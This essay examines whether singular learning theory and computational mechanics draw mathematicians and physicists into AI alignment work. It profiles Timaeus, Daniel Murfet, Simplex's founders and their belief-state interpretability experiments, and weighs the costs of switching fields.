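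He also inferred how much money scientists would want for changing direction from the money on offer, the similarity between each scientist's earlier work and the topic, and whether they applied. To change their research by 30%, a common amount in his data, they would need to expect roughly $4 million, which is more than any of the NIH's common grants provides.

An earlier draft, whose abstract is reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), measured change differently. It put the price of a one-standard-deviation change at an extra $1 million a year, four times the usual funding. The two figures are hard to compare, but both are large. Similarity to past work mattered much more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being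 at the 80th percentile.

The $4 million figure does not carry over to a geometer. It is research funding, not pay, and it covers the staff and equipment of a biomedical laboratory, which a geometer does not need. She would also be moving much further from her field than a scientist switching between two medical topics. And an alignment programme can look for the few scientists who already want to leave their fields, rather than having to persuade the average one. In *The Elasticity of Science*, the published version of the study, Myers (2020) found a related advantage for the NIH. The scientists who pursued targeted grants were more productive, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

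The fading is more worrying for SLT because it suggests that funding can change researchers' direction without making the change permanent. If funders withdrew, some mathematicians would probably go back to geometry. However, Myers knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change the focus of their laboratories. Fellowships such as those from Principles of Intelligence come closer to that.

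Apart from the financial cost, researchers who change field risk having less impact. Hill and colleagues, in *The pivot penalty in research* (Nature, 2025), measured how far millions of papers and patents departed from their authors' earlier work. The further researchers moved, the less impact their new work tended to have, and this penalty had grown over five decades. It also appeared when outside events, including the COVID-19 pandemic, drew researchers into new subjects, so weaker researchers changing topic more often cannot fully explain it.

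The penalty may be smaller in a young field, where a newcomer has less to catch up on and the established researchers are only a few years ahead. In any case, impact on later papers and patents is a poor measure of whether research makes AI safer. A change of field can also bring in ideas that insiders lack. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay and his co-authors found that after a star scientist died, outsiders entered the star's field and produced work that was unusually likely to be highly cited. They had apparently stayed away because they did not want to challenge a leading figure. These outsiders chose their moment and their problem, so they are not typical of people who change field, but they may be fairly typical of mathematicians who approach alignment on their own initiative.

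### What newcomers cost the people already there

The Soviet émigrés reduced American mathematicians' output more where their fields overlapped more closely, which matters for SLT. Borjas and Doran could measure the effect because decades of isolation had left Soviet and American mathematicians with different specialities. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but 0.06 in statistics. Americans who worked on integral equations therefore faced many new competitors after 1992, while American statisticians faced hardly any.

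The study covered 336 émigrés to the United States and 29,392 mathematicians already there. Borjas and Doran scored each American by the correlation between the fields they had published in and the fields Soviet mathematicians favoured. They then compared how the output of high and low scorers changed after 1992. A perfect correlation, compared with none, reduced output by 0.13 papers a year. Over 17 years that is 2.2 papers, about a third of the 6.8 the average American mathematician published in that period.

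But a perfect correlation is an extreme case. Among the ten most prolific Americans, the highest correlation was 0.63. For someone with a correlation of 0.3, the same arithmetic gives a loss of about a tenth.

The émigrés changed country but could keep their subjects, and they were an exceptional group, averaging 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008. Their experience is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a geometer retrains as an experimenter, but it is more relevant to SLT if, as its supporters hope, SLT lets recruits go on using the mathematics they know. In that case recruits would compete mainly with people who have similar skills, such as other theorists applying for the same few alignment posts, and much less with engineers at empirical labs, unless theory and experiment shared funding or supervisors.

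The émigrés' own doctoral students had more productive careers than other students at the same universities. But students whose American advisers worked in Soviet-style fields lost more than the émigrés' students gained. Unemployment among new American PhDs in mathematics was 12% in 1991, which the American Mathematical Society blamed partly on competition from recent immigrants. Losses like these are less likely in alignment organisations, because they can create posts more easily.

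### Whether familiar mathematics makes the move cheaper

Supporters of SLT have a good reply to the evidence that changing field is difficult. If scientists are more willing to move to work that resembles their own, a programme built on algebraic geometry should attract algebraic geometers much more easily than one built on language-model experiments. Gautheron (2023) likewise found that the difficulty of learning a new area shapes how scientists redirect their efforts, which makes their existing knowledge more valuable. Murfet is an obvious example, as is Simon Pepin Lehalleur, another algebraic geometer who took up geometric questions in SLT.

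But knowing geometry shortens the retraining for SLT less than it seems to. Murfet describes SLT as having two parts. One uses resolution of singularities to evaluate integrals, and the other uses the theory of empirical processes, which concerns random fluctuations in a finite sample. A geometer already knows some of the first part but usually little of the second. Murfet had to learn statistics and empirical processes, though it helped that he had always been a programmer. By the time of the AXRP interview, he and his colleagues had been studying SLT for three or four years.

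In 2024, Murfet thought his group was still a few months from having a good starting point even for people with a geometric background. Researchers find it hard to get any intuition from resolution of singularities, so the group was reworking the theory with jet schemes, another way to study singular points, with more emphasis on motion. At that stage he, Pepin Lehalleur and one doctoral student were more or less the only people working on SLT with a strong background in geometry.

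Personal contact may have eased Murfet's move into alignment as much as the mathematics did. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who later helped to develop the SLT agenda, emailed Murfet to ask what the theory could contribute to alignment. Murfet missed the first email, and Gietelink Oldenziel wrote again. Murfet first answered that he did not think SLT was useful for alignment, but he changed his mind after more reading and many conversations, particularly with Matt Farrugia-Roberts, a former master's student who already cared about the problem. This fits Gautheron's finding that social capital, roughly a researcher's network of collaborators, matters more in moves between distant fields than in moves between closer ones. Alignment programmes that don't involve SLT could also contact mathematicians personally and follow up.

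Whether a quicker switch is better also depends on the value of the work that follows. Suppose a geometer needs six months to become productive in SLT and two years in empirical safety work, and that a year of SLT is again worth half a year of experiments. Over five years, SLT gives her 4.5 productive years worth 2.25 units, while empirical work gives her three years worth 3 units. The two are equal at three and a half years, and SLT is the better choice over any shorter period. People who expect transformative AI very soon therefore have a reason to use mathematicians for the mathematics they already know, provided that it is relevant to the problem at all. If she would never agree to spend two years retraining, SLT is the better choice over any period.

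The most serious objection is that familiar mathematics may attract people to the tool rather than the problem. Murfet's account partly supports this. When he first read about alignment, the parts he immediately understood were the mathematical ones, such as the work of Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant. Someone in that position can easily assume that the part they understand is the part that matters. Murfet said it had been reasonable in 2023 to suspect that SLT was a nerd-snipe.

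The same suspicion applies to mechanistic interpretability, which Nanda calls "an enormous nerd snipe" because people find it romantic to study an alien mind. He thinks it is probably too popular compared with other alignment research. By his account, AI safety loses less when an SLT programme recruits someone who would otherwise have gone into mechanistic interpretability than when it recruits someone from a neglected kind of empirical work.

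We learn more from what recruits do once mathematics is no longer the obstacle than from why they came. In the LLC project, nobody fully understood why the sampler worked, and there were no exact values to check the language model estimates against. A geometer who cared mainly about alignment might set singularities aside for a year to learn computational statistics, while one who cared mainly about geometry would prove another, quite possibly good, theorem about singularities.

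## Whom singular learning theory brought into alignment

SLT entered alignment research because a few people who already cared about alignment went looking for it. For most of its history, the people working on the theory were Watanabe, his students and a few collaborators, mostly in Japan. Murfet told AXRP that he was reading Watanabe's book in Melbourne with a few students when Gietelink Oldenziel contacted him.

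### From a seminar to an organisation

Murfet had founded metauni, an online learning community that ran hundreds of seminars, some on alignment. His first plan for applying SLT to alignment came out of metauni, according to a proposal he and three colleagues posted on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to fund. Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel introduced the theory to alignment researchers in a series of posts on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the field's discussion happens. Filan, the AXRP interviewer, remembers Hoogland telling him at a conference that he was interested in "this weird math theory". Some time in 2023, it seemed to Filan that everyone was talking about it.

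The turning point was a free summit in Berkeley from 19 June to 1 July 2023, which Lin (2023) announced in *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*. The first week was tutorials, which the organisers streamed online, and the second was research talks. About 40 people attended in person and 140 online. The developmental interpretability agenda came out of the summit.

Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and a fourth organiser, Stan van Wingerden, then asked Manifund's donors to pay for six months of research into whether networks acquire their internal structure in phase transitions, as the new agenda assumed. "This agenda and its impact would not exist without us", they wrote. That claim is about the agenda and leaves open what the four of them would have done instead. The donors gave about $145,000. One of the main donors was Evan Hubinger, who had supervised Hoogland at MATS.

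The group launched Timaeus in October 2023, with recruitment already part of its case for SLT. In its announcement, Timaeus argued that AI safety was short of senior researchers and mentors, and that SLT could help established scientists from mathematics, physics and biology enter the field.

A seven-day conference in Oxford that November brought in academics from Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan, and two further days introduced senior researchers to long-term open problems. Timaeus also hoped to pilot a course at the University of Melbourne called "Mathematical Methods in AI Safety". In late 2025, it was promoting a six-week programme in Sydney for mathematicians who wanted to contribute but did not know where to start. Its progress reports for its first four months and for 2024 list events and papers, but not the number of visiting academics who went on to do safety work, which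 would be the best test of the plan.

Timaeus grew slowly. Four months after its launch, it had six people, whom it paid well below the usual rates in AI safety, and said it was short of senior researchers who could lead projects. A year later, it had eight people and around $2.5 million for 2025.

Timaeus's job advertisements suggest that its later recruits were different from its founders. In early 2025, it advertised for a research lead, two research scientists and a research engineer, at salaries of $70,000 to $140,000. None of the jobs required in-depth knowledge of SLT. The scientists needed strong mathematics and a deep understanding of machine learning, and would run experiments on language models. The lead needed a deep understanding of alignment.

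A geometer with no machine learning experience would not have met these requirements, and many people who met them could also have applied to an empirical lab. Timaeus' *Research Scientist and Research Engineer Roles* advertised similar work in January 2026, on contracts paying $50 to $100 an hour. The people Timaeus hired may not have matched its advertisements, but the share diverted from other alignment work probably rose as Timaeus grew.

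In June 2026, Timaeus researchers helped form the organisation now called Resolution (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). Murfet, Hoogland and van Wingerden are on its founding team. Resolution has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving but does not currently plan to hire people who need a lot of mentoring. A mathematics student who wants to enter alignment through SLT may therefore have to start elsewhere.

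### Where the early researchers came from

The table covers thirteen people: the four who proposed the project, everyone else who co-wrote the group's first four papers, and Pepin Lehalleur, who led the later position paper on SLT and alignment. It relies on short public biographies and what Murfet told AXRP. A "new entrant" is someone who seems to have reached safety work through SLT.

| Person | Earlier field | First known safety work | Did it come before SLT? | What came next | Group |
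|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Murfet | Algebraic geometry, logic | Plan for SLT in alignment | No | Timaeus, Resolution | New entrant |
| Liam Carroll | Mathematics (master's thesis on SLT) | Developmental interpretability | No | Gradient Institute | New entrant |
| Simon Pepin Lehalleur | Algebraic geometry | Geometry of SLT | Apparently not | Position paper, 2025 | New entrant |
| Jesse Hoogland | Theoretical physics, health start-up | MATS, David Krueger's lab | Probably | Timaeus, Resolution | Already in safety |
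| Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel | Mathematics | Asked Murfet about alignment | Probably | Timaeus | Already in safety |
| Matthew Farrugia-Roberts | Master's student of Murfet | David Krueger's lab | Probably | Independent research | Already in safety |
| Stan van Wingerden | Theoretical physics, algorithmic trading | SLT | Unknown | Timaeus, Resolution | Unclear |
| Susan Wei | Statistics | LLC estimation | Unknown | More papers on SLT | Unclear |
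| Edmund Lau | Doctoral student of Murfet | LLC estimation | Unknown | More papers on SLT | Unclear |
| Zhongtian Chen | Geometry (doctoral student of Murfet) | Phase transitions in a toy model | Unknown | More papers on SLT | Unclear |
| George Wang | Unknown | LLC estimation | Unknown | Timaeus | Unclear |
| Zach Furman | Unknown | Independent research | Unknown | Timaeus | Unclear |
| Jake Mendel | Unknown | Independent research | Unknown | Apollo Research, another safety organisation | Unclear |

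Three of the thirteen are new entrants, three were probably in the field already, and seven are unclear. Job titles do not settle the unclear cases. When Timaeus launched, it described both Furman and Carroll as independent AI safety researchers, but Gradient Institute's profile *Liam Carroll* shows that Carroll wrote his thesis on SLT before he did any of the safety work it lists. The same description therefore does not establish that Furman was already in the field.

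A researcher already in AI safety would not necessarily have done empirical work. Hoogland and Farrugia-Roberts had both been research assistants in David Krueger's AI safety lab, so they might well have gone on to run experiments. Gietelink Oldenziel, who has a mathematics background, might have chosen another branch of alignment theory. If only Hoogland and Farrugia-Roberts were displaced, the displaced share *b* is 2 in 13, or 15%. If all seven unclear cases were displaced too, it is 9 in 13, or 69%.

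The upper limit is implausibly high. Lau and Chen were Murfet's doctoral students and Wei held a university post in statistics, so none of them was an obvious candidate for an empirical safety lab. Counting all three as new entrants lowers the limit to 6 in 13, or 46%.

If, as in the earlier illustration, a year of SLT work is worth half a year of experiments and mentoring takes a tenth of a year, the early group's effect lies between a gain of about 0.25 and a loss of about 0.06 per recruit per year. The early recruiting was therefore probably worthwhile if SLT work has that value, but moving two or three people from one group to another would change the share a good deal.

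The sample also leaves out nearly everyone who tried SLT and gave it up. Around 180 people took part in the summit, and most of them do not appear in the table. Some may have gone on to other safety work that they would never otherwise have found, which would count in SLT's favour. Others were already in the field and lost some time. Filan took only a week off to listen to the lectures, but three MATS scholars, Cindy Wu, Garrett Baker and Xinyu Qian, later worked on developmental interpretability. They had already joined a safety programme, so at least some of that time would probably have gone to other safety research.

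Four of the other twelve people in the table had studied under Murfet. Much of SLT's early recruiting was therefore one professor changing direction and some of his students working on the same thing. This is weak evidence that the theory appeals to mathematicians in general, but it shows how much one senior recruit can contribute. The net-gain formula subtracts mentoring, but Murfet could provide it because he arrived with experience of supervising students and running a research group.

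### What Murfet says moved him

Murfet's earlier career had nothing to do with AI safety. The University of Melbourne's staff page *Dr Daniel Murfet* gives his interests as mathematical logic, algebraic geometry and topological field theories, and lists papers on subjects such as matrix factorisations. MATS's profile *Daniel Murfet (Dan)* dates his departure from academia to early 2025, more than a year after Timaeus launched. He gave up tenure to become director of research at Timaeus.

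By his own account, his change of direction began with progress in AI. He had followed deep learning as a spectator since about 2012. Then he saw AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and an early paper on scaling laws, and began to think that deep learning contained something scientifically deep. He looked for a way to study it with the mathematics he had, which led him to Watanabe's book. He put the book away at first because he could not believe that geometry was useful for statistics. At that stage he was trying to understand learning machines rather than make them safe.

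Murfet had already read Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, on the danger of machines that people cannot control. He thought the problem serious but not pressing, "because AI didn't work". Later he came to believe that AI would work, but he did not connect that belief to Wiener's warning until Gietelink Oldenziel's question prompted him to.

He told AXRP that this would not have been enough without a change in how he felt about mathematics. He had thought of his research as adding a brick to a wall that people were building together. If he did not add a particular brick, decades might pass before someone else did. But if a machine would soon do the same work in 20 seconds for five cents' worth of electricity, doing it a few years earlier hardly seemed worth a career. The more he believed this, the harder he found it to continue his old research. Alignment gave him a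 use for what he called his comparative advantage in theory and mathematics.

SLT was one of several causes of Murfet's move into alignment, and probably a necessary one. Progress in AI had weakened his attachment to pure mathematics before he took alignment seriously. But Gietelink Oldenziel wrote to him because he worked on SLT, and would have had little reason to write to a specialist in matrix factorisations. The theory also gave Murfet work he could start immediately. Without it, he would most likely have stayed at his university and studied learning machines in some other way. It is hard to imagine him running experiments at an empirical safety lab, so he counts as a new entrant to the field on almost any account.

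Murfet's story is less encouraging as a model for recruiting others, because he was ready to leave his subject and many of his colleagues may not be. A geometer who still feels that her theorems matter may find SLT interesting, read a few papers and go back to her own work.

### What the recruits produced

The worth of this recruiting also depends on *s*, the value of a year of SLT work. Most results from before 2025 showed that researchers could apply the theory to neural networks at all. In 2023, mostly before Timaeus existed, Lau, Wei, Murfet and Wang worked out how to estimate the LLC. Timaeus then tested its assumption about phase transitions. The changes it found in small transformers were not always fast when measured in training steps, so it began to call them developmental stages rather than phase transitions, a sensible retreat from its original claim.

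In 2024 the group estimated LLCs for individual attention heads and watched the heads take on different roles during training. Some learned to match brackets, and some specialised in code rather than ordinary language.

By early 2025, Timaeus had scaled up LLC estimation to models with billions of parameters. Its researchers had worried that larger models would need far more samples, but a few hundred samples from a handful of runs often gave consistent measurements. They called this a remarkable empirical fact, though consistent measurements can still be wrong.

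Later papers, which Timaeus listed on its website in January 2026, apply the theory to more kinds of question:

- Urdshals and colleagues study how far a network can be compressed, using SLT to extend the principle that the best model is the one that allows the shortest description of the data.
- Lee and colleagues study how much one training example affects what a network does with another. Existing methods treat this influence as fixed, while Lee and colleagues argue that it changes as the network passes from one stage to the next.
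- Elliott and colleagues take the idea of learning in stages into reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

This is a respectable output for a small group. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* estimates that the whole area, including work that does not use SLT, has 10 to 50 full-time researchers.

There is less to report on safety itself. In February 2025, Timaeus aimed to demonstrate concrete safety improvements for the most advanced models within six to twelve months. It had asked for money in Manifund's *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp* to study how deeply safety training changes a model. Donors did not fully fund the proposal, so the team turned to a project with the UK AI Security Institute to tell whether a model passes a test because it has memorised the answers or because it has learned something general.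 In December 2025, Hoogland still described using these tools to steer training as initial work.

Resolution's founders acknowledged in June 2026 that no existing non-profit working on alignment theory had yet affected how deep learning works at the largest scale. Timaeus was one of those non-profits, and its leaders were among Resolution's founders. A supporter who puts *s* at 0.5 or more is therefore relying mainly on what SLT may do later.

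### Skalse's criticism

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse, who had attended the Berkeley summit, disputed one of the main reasons for expecting such a payoff. He argued that SLT does not explain why neural networks generalise, meaning why they do well on unseen data. His example was a 15-parameter model that learns polynomials. SLT's theorems apply to it, yet an odd-looking polynomial can count as simpler in the model than an obvious one. A low learning coefficient shows that a function is easy to specify within a particular model, but not that it is simple in the ordinary sense or a good guess.

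Murfet replied in the comments that people conflate two questions. The first is how a model with a huge number of parameters can generalise at all, which he thought SLT came close to answering. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise so well on real data, and he agreed with Skalse that SLT was far from answering it. He now saw SLT's value in explaining phase transitions and how structure emerges in a network, and Skalse also expected it to be useful there.

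This lowers *s* for anyone who hoped the theory alone would predict which solution a network will settle on. SLT implies that a simple but dangerous solution can beat a complicated and safe one, but not which solutions are simple for a real network. Researchers have to measure that, so the value of SLT work depends heavily on how good the measurements are.

Some people may have come to SLT because they thought it explained more than it did. In the exchange, Murfet said he had met people at the Berkeley summit and elsewhere who believed that SLT had solved the second question. He accepted that some introductory posts had encouraged this mistake, and he called the title of Hoogland's post, "Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick", clickbaity. Carroll defended his own post's title by arguing that hardly anybody had heard of SLT, so it made sense to get readers' attention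 first and explain the details later. That is a reasonable way to publicise a neglected theory. But if any alignment researchers dropped other projects in the mistaken belief that SLT had explained generalisation, the field lost the work they would have done on those projects.

### Whether SLT makes AI more capable

A good theory of deep learning might also help people build more powerful AI. Any harm from this would reduce *s* and could make it negative.

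Murfet told AXRP that he had discussed this with many people and still had no systematic way to weigh the risk. He said theory is harder to judge in advance than experiments because one result can suddenly explain many things, and that his answer might look foolish within six months.

Murfet thought the risk depended on what was holding AI back. If companies can reach dangerous capabilities without any deep new insight, SLT makes little difference. If progress stalls until somebody understands how networks turn data into structure, SLT might supply that understanding. He favoured going ahead, saying it would be extremely embarrassing to face disaster and then learn that a fairly small number of people could have prevented it by thinking hard for a few years. He would reconsider if progress reached a plateau and theory looked likely to end it.

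There has been little sign of such a plateau since. Resolution's founders point to rapid improvement in coding agents since late 2025 and to AI models making progress in mathematical research. By Murfet's test, the risk now looks smaller than it did in 2024. But a small contribution to a very large harm can still be serious, as with harmful jobs.

As a precaution, Timaeus's founders put a fellowship for assessing the risk into their first funding proposal, and they decided project by project whether to publish. Resolution intends to publish openly by default, after checking whether the work could be misused.

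Recruiting carries a similar risk, since a physicist who learns about deep learning through SLT could later take a job making AI more powerful. Timaeus acknowledged this when it launched, and replied that scientists were already starting to think about AI's dangers on their own, so the open questions were when they would start to contribute and what they would work on. That is a fair answer to the worry about capabilities, but it weakens the case that SLT brings in new people. If mathematicians and physicists were coming anyway, SLT deserves credit only for getting them to start sooner and for any improvement in what they chose to work on.

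## Physicists who moved into interpretability

Physicists help test Timaeus's reply, because some of them entered AI safety without SLT. Their training resembles that of SLT's recruits, but most of the physicists described here went into more experimental work. If they did well after entering by other routes, SLT seems less necessary for bringing such people into the field.

The best-documented case is Simplex, a research organisation that theoretical physicist Paul Riechers and experimental neuroscientist Adam Shai founded in 2024. Their achievements depended on both kinds of expertise.

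### Guessing a hidden state

Simplex works with computational mechanics, which grew out of chaos theory and information theory. It concerns what an observer must remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible. Riechers told Filan (2024), in *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, that an observer can lump together any two pasts that lead to the same predictions about the whole future.

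The standard example is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. An observer who sees only the symbols assigns a probability to each hidden state and updates these probabilities as each symbol arrives. Researchers call this set of probabilities a belief state.

Suppose a machine has two hidden states, 1 and 2. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. Then it prints a letter. In state 1 it prints A with probability 0.8 and otherwise B. In state 2 it prints B with probability 0.8 and otherwise A.

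An observer who gives states 1 and 2 even odds sees an A. The chance of state 1 and an A was 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the chance of state 2 and an A was 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Her belief in state 1 rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 0.8.

Now she sees a B. She first allows for a possible switch, which lowers her belief in state 1 to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The probability of getting a B from state 1 is then 0.74 × 0.2 = 0.148, and from state 2 it is 0.26 × 0.8 = 0.208, so her belief in state 1 drops to 0.148/0.356, or about 0.42. It would have been 0.58 if the letters had come in the order BA, so she needs to know their order as well as how many of each she has seen.

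In general, if η is the row of current beliefs, the new beliefs after symbol *x* are

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**).

Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of moving from one hidden state to another while printing *x*. The **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries, and dividing by it makes the new beliefs sum to one.

With two hidden states, a belief is a point on a line, and with three, it is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each letter maps the whole triangle to a smaller, skewed triangle inside it, and the next letter does the same to the result. After many letters, the possible beliefs can form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

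### Looking for the fractal in a transformer

Transformers learn to predict the next symbol, so they might need to keep track of beliefs like these. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested this on a process called Mess3, which works like the machine above but has a third state and a third letter. It stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then prints the letter belonging to its state with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075. They trained the network only on strings of As, Bs and Cs, without giving it the hidden states or the correct beliefs.

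It was a tiny network with four layers. A list of 64 numbers, the residual stream, carried information from each layer to the next. For every possible input of up to ten letters, the team worked out the belief an ideal observer would hold. They then used linear regression to find the best map of the form

b ≈ W a + c,

where *a* is the 64 numbers in the last layer and *b* is the three probabilities. When they plotted the results, the predicted fractal appeared. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.02 in a probability.

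Regression can find patterns that are not there, so the team ran controls. They fitted the map on a fifth of the data and got a similar error on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map sent every point to the middle of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so it was not built into the architecture.

The striking fractal does not by itself show that the network represents more than its next prediction. In Mess3, a linear formula converts the probabilities of the next letter into beliefs, so a network that represented only those probabilities would have produced the same fractal.

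A second process gives better evidence. It repeatedly outputs two random bits, then a third that shows whether those two differed. An observer of this process can hold 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit but not for later ones. The network distinguished these beliefs, which it would not need to do if it tracked only its next prediction. Distances between the beliefs decoded from the network matched the true distances closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), while distances between next-bit predictions matched them poorly (R² = 0.31). The regression worked only when the team combined all the layers, so the network had apparently spread the information across them.

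These processes had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, whereas a language model's vocabulary has more than 50,000 tokens. Shai and his colleagues also had not shown that the network used the beliefs to make its predictions.

### From toy processes to language models

The next question was how a transformer could update beliefs at all. An ideal observer updates its beliefs one symbol at a time, but a transformer's attention mechanism combines information from all the earlier symbols at once by adding it up. In *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), Piotrowski and colleagues rewrote the update formula to fit this constraint. The new formula predicted different shapes for the network's activity after the first attention layer, and the experiments mostly matched those predictions.

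According to the paper's list of contributions, Mateusz Piotrowski discovered the algorithm and ran most of the experiments with Shai as his mentor, and Riechers developed the mathematics with both of them. One theorist could thus supply the theory for a largely experimental project.

Another project studied how a network works out what kind of text it is reading. Simplex (2025) illustrated the problem with 29 coins, whose chances of landing heads run evenly from 1/30 to 29/30. Someone picks a coin, which happens to be the fair one, and the network has to predict the tosses. An ideal observer starts by giving heads a probability of one half, for a loss of exactly one bit per toss. If the first toss is heads, she suspects a biased coin and raises her estimate to 0.66. Because the coin is fair, her average loss rises to 1.07 bits, so a little evidence has made her predictions worse. Simplex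 predicted this temporary rise before finding it in trained networks, which shows that the theory does more than redescribe what a network has done.

Real text reflects many things at once, such as the language, the topic and the writer's mood. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five hidden processes so that each token reflected all five. Tracking every combination of their states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take 5 × 2 = 10. The trained networks used about ten. Even when the team linked the processes, so that separate tracking made the predictions worse, the networks started by tracking them separately. This is encouraging for interpretability, because ten dimensions in five separate groups are far easier to study than 242 that mix the processes.

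Evidence from ordinary language models is more mixed. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for belief triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts in a model trained on real text. Several groups of features looked promising, but only one could be used both to predict the model's behaviour and to change it.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) had more success with artificial data in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six openly available language models strings of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden processes. They had designed 30 of these processes themselves, so those 30 were probably not in the models' training data. The models learned to predict the letters as they processed each string. By the end of each string, linear regression could recover the correct beliefs from the models' activity, with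 a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

The team then replaced the belief at the last ten positions with a different one. The models' predictions shifted to match the new belief, while inserting a random belief did not move them towards the same target. This is the causal evidence that the 2024 experiment lacked. But the team chose processes that the models predicted well and whose beliefs had a distinctive shape, and the data were strings of Fs, Qs and Vs, which are very different from conversation.

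Computational mechanics has correctly predicted structure in networks that were not built with it in mind, but published results do not yet show that it has made a deployed model safer. According to *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), reinforcement learning researchers arrived at the same belief states independently, in work that goes back to 1965. A machine-learning researcher could have run the fractal experiment without any physics, but the people who thought of running it already knew computational mechanics.

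### How Simplex's founders got there

In about 2005, Riechers took a class with Jim Crutchfield, the leading figure in computational mechanics, and he later did his doctorate in Crutchfield's group. He then spent five years as a research fellow in Singapore, according to MATS. He told Filan that Crutchfield's group used to regard neural networks as unprincipled. Image generators and ChatGPT later unsettled him, but he did not think he had anything to contribute.

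At that point Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had twice emailed Murfet, got in touch and said computational mechanics was the answer to AI safety. Riechers thought he sounded like "a crazy person" but was already worried about AI, so he heard him out. Riechers objected that transformers pass information forward through their layers without looping back, while computational mechanics is about things that change over time. Further conversations persuaded him that a transformer's internal state does change over time in the relevant sense, as the transformer moves through a text.

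Shai was training rats at Stanford when ChatGPT came out. It upset his ideas about what intelligence requires, and he began to worry about where the technology would lead. He had come across computational mechanics about eight years earlier and had talked about it so much since then that it annoyed his lab mates. He had also met Gietelink Oldenziel and raised the same objection as Riechers. He and Riechers started work with Gietelink Oldenziel and Sarah Marzen, who had published on computational mechanics with Crutchfield and kept her college post.

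Riechers brought the formula for updating beliefs and years of practice with the mathematics around it. He had to learn how transformers work, with Shai's help, and he spent early 2024 as a MATS scholar among people who knew machine learning. Shai brought experimental experience from a field where, as in interpretability, researchers record activity inside a network and try to explain behaviour. He says he still can't follow all the mathematics. Since neither had to master the other's specialty, they probably avoided much of the retraining that changing fields usually requires. They had their first result within about a year of starting to talk.

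Without computational mechanics, Riechers would most likely have gone to Spain, where he was about to accept a job that would have led to tenure. He had already decided that he had nothing to offer AI safety. He therefore counts as a new entrant, although his worry about AI might have brought him in later.

Shai is harder to classify as added or diverted. He told Mahalingam (2025), in *Understanding intelligence*, that interpretability is very similar to the neuroscience he used to do. With his background as an experimenter and his worries, he could have joined an empirical interpretability team. If he would have done so, he was diverted, though the field may have lost little, since much of his current work is experimental.

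Riechers and Shai had both known computational mechanics for years without working on AI safety, so familiarity with the theory was not enough to attract them. Riechers worried about AI first, then saw that he could use the theory to do something about it. Shai became worried and curious at the same time, and he told Filan that he often feels the tension between the two. Murfet took up singular learning theory first and connected it with the dangers of AI later.

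This suggests that mathematical theories attract a narrower group of scientists than supporters usually claim. A theory may do little to convince scientists that AI is dangerous, but it can show those who already think so that they can help. Theories other than SLT could also do this. Only some physicists are already worried about AI, though their number has probably grown a good deal since 2023.

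### Simplex grows

In 2024, Simplex told donors on Manifund that its main constraint was a lack of staff. The two founders had a seed donation and $30,000 in committed grants, and wanted to hire two scientists and two engineers for a year. They also listed ways the project might fail: the important facts about AI systems might depend on details of their architecture, real models might predict too imperfectly for a theory of ideal prediction to apply, and the methods might not work on the largest models. The experiments on open language models have eased the third worry somewhat, but those models are much smaller than the most advanced ones.

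The Astera Institute, a private research organisation with an endowment of more than $3 billion, then became Simplex's main backer. By February 2026, seven people listed Simplex as their affiliation on the paper on factored representations. If Astera would otherwise have spent the money on neuroscience, funding them took little away from other AI safety work. But Balcells and colleagues also thank Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the UK AI Security Institute, all of which support other safety research.

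Like Timaeus, Simplex now advertises for people whom an empirical lab might also want. In its *Research Scientist* advertisement for Simplex, Astera prefers a doctorate in physics, computer science, neuroscience or mathematics and extensive machine-learning experience, though it also encourages people with unusual backgrounds to apply. In its *Senior Research Scientist* advertisement, Simplex seeks people who can both do rigorous mathematics and work directly with real models. The founders are more open as mentors at MATS, where they accept people who are strong in either mathematical modelling or engineering.

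Simplex leads the safety part of an Astera programme that also tries to engineer general intelligence using ideas from neuroscience. A better account of how networks represent the world might help the engineers too. On its *AI Safety* page, Astera promises to assess potential harms before releasing code or results, but it would be judging its own work.

### Three physicists who needed no special theory

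Max Tegmark was a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 to reduce the risks from powerful technologies, including AI. He later moved his research into machine learning. His group brought from physics a preference for finding simple geometry in complicated data, but had to learn how to train and probe language models. It helped show, for example, that these models arrange the days of the week in a circle, a result that Shai and colleagues hoped to explain with their own theory. Tegmark was campaigning on AI risk before he studied networks, so he would have entered the field without any theory to attract him.

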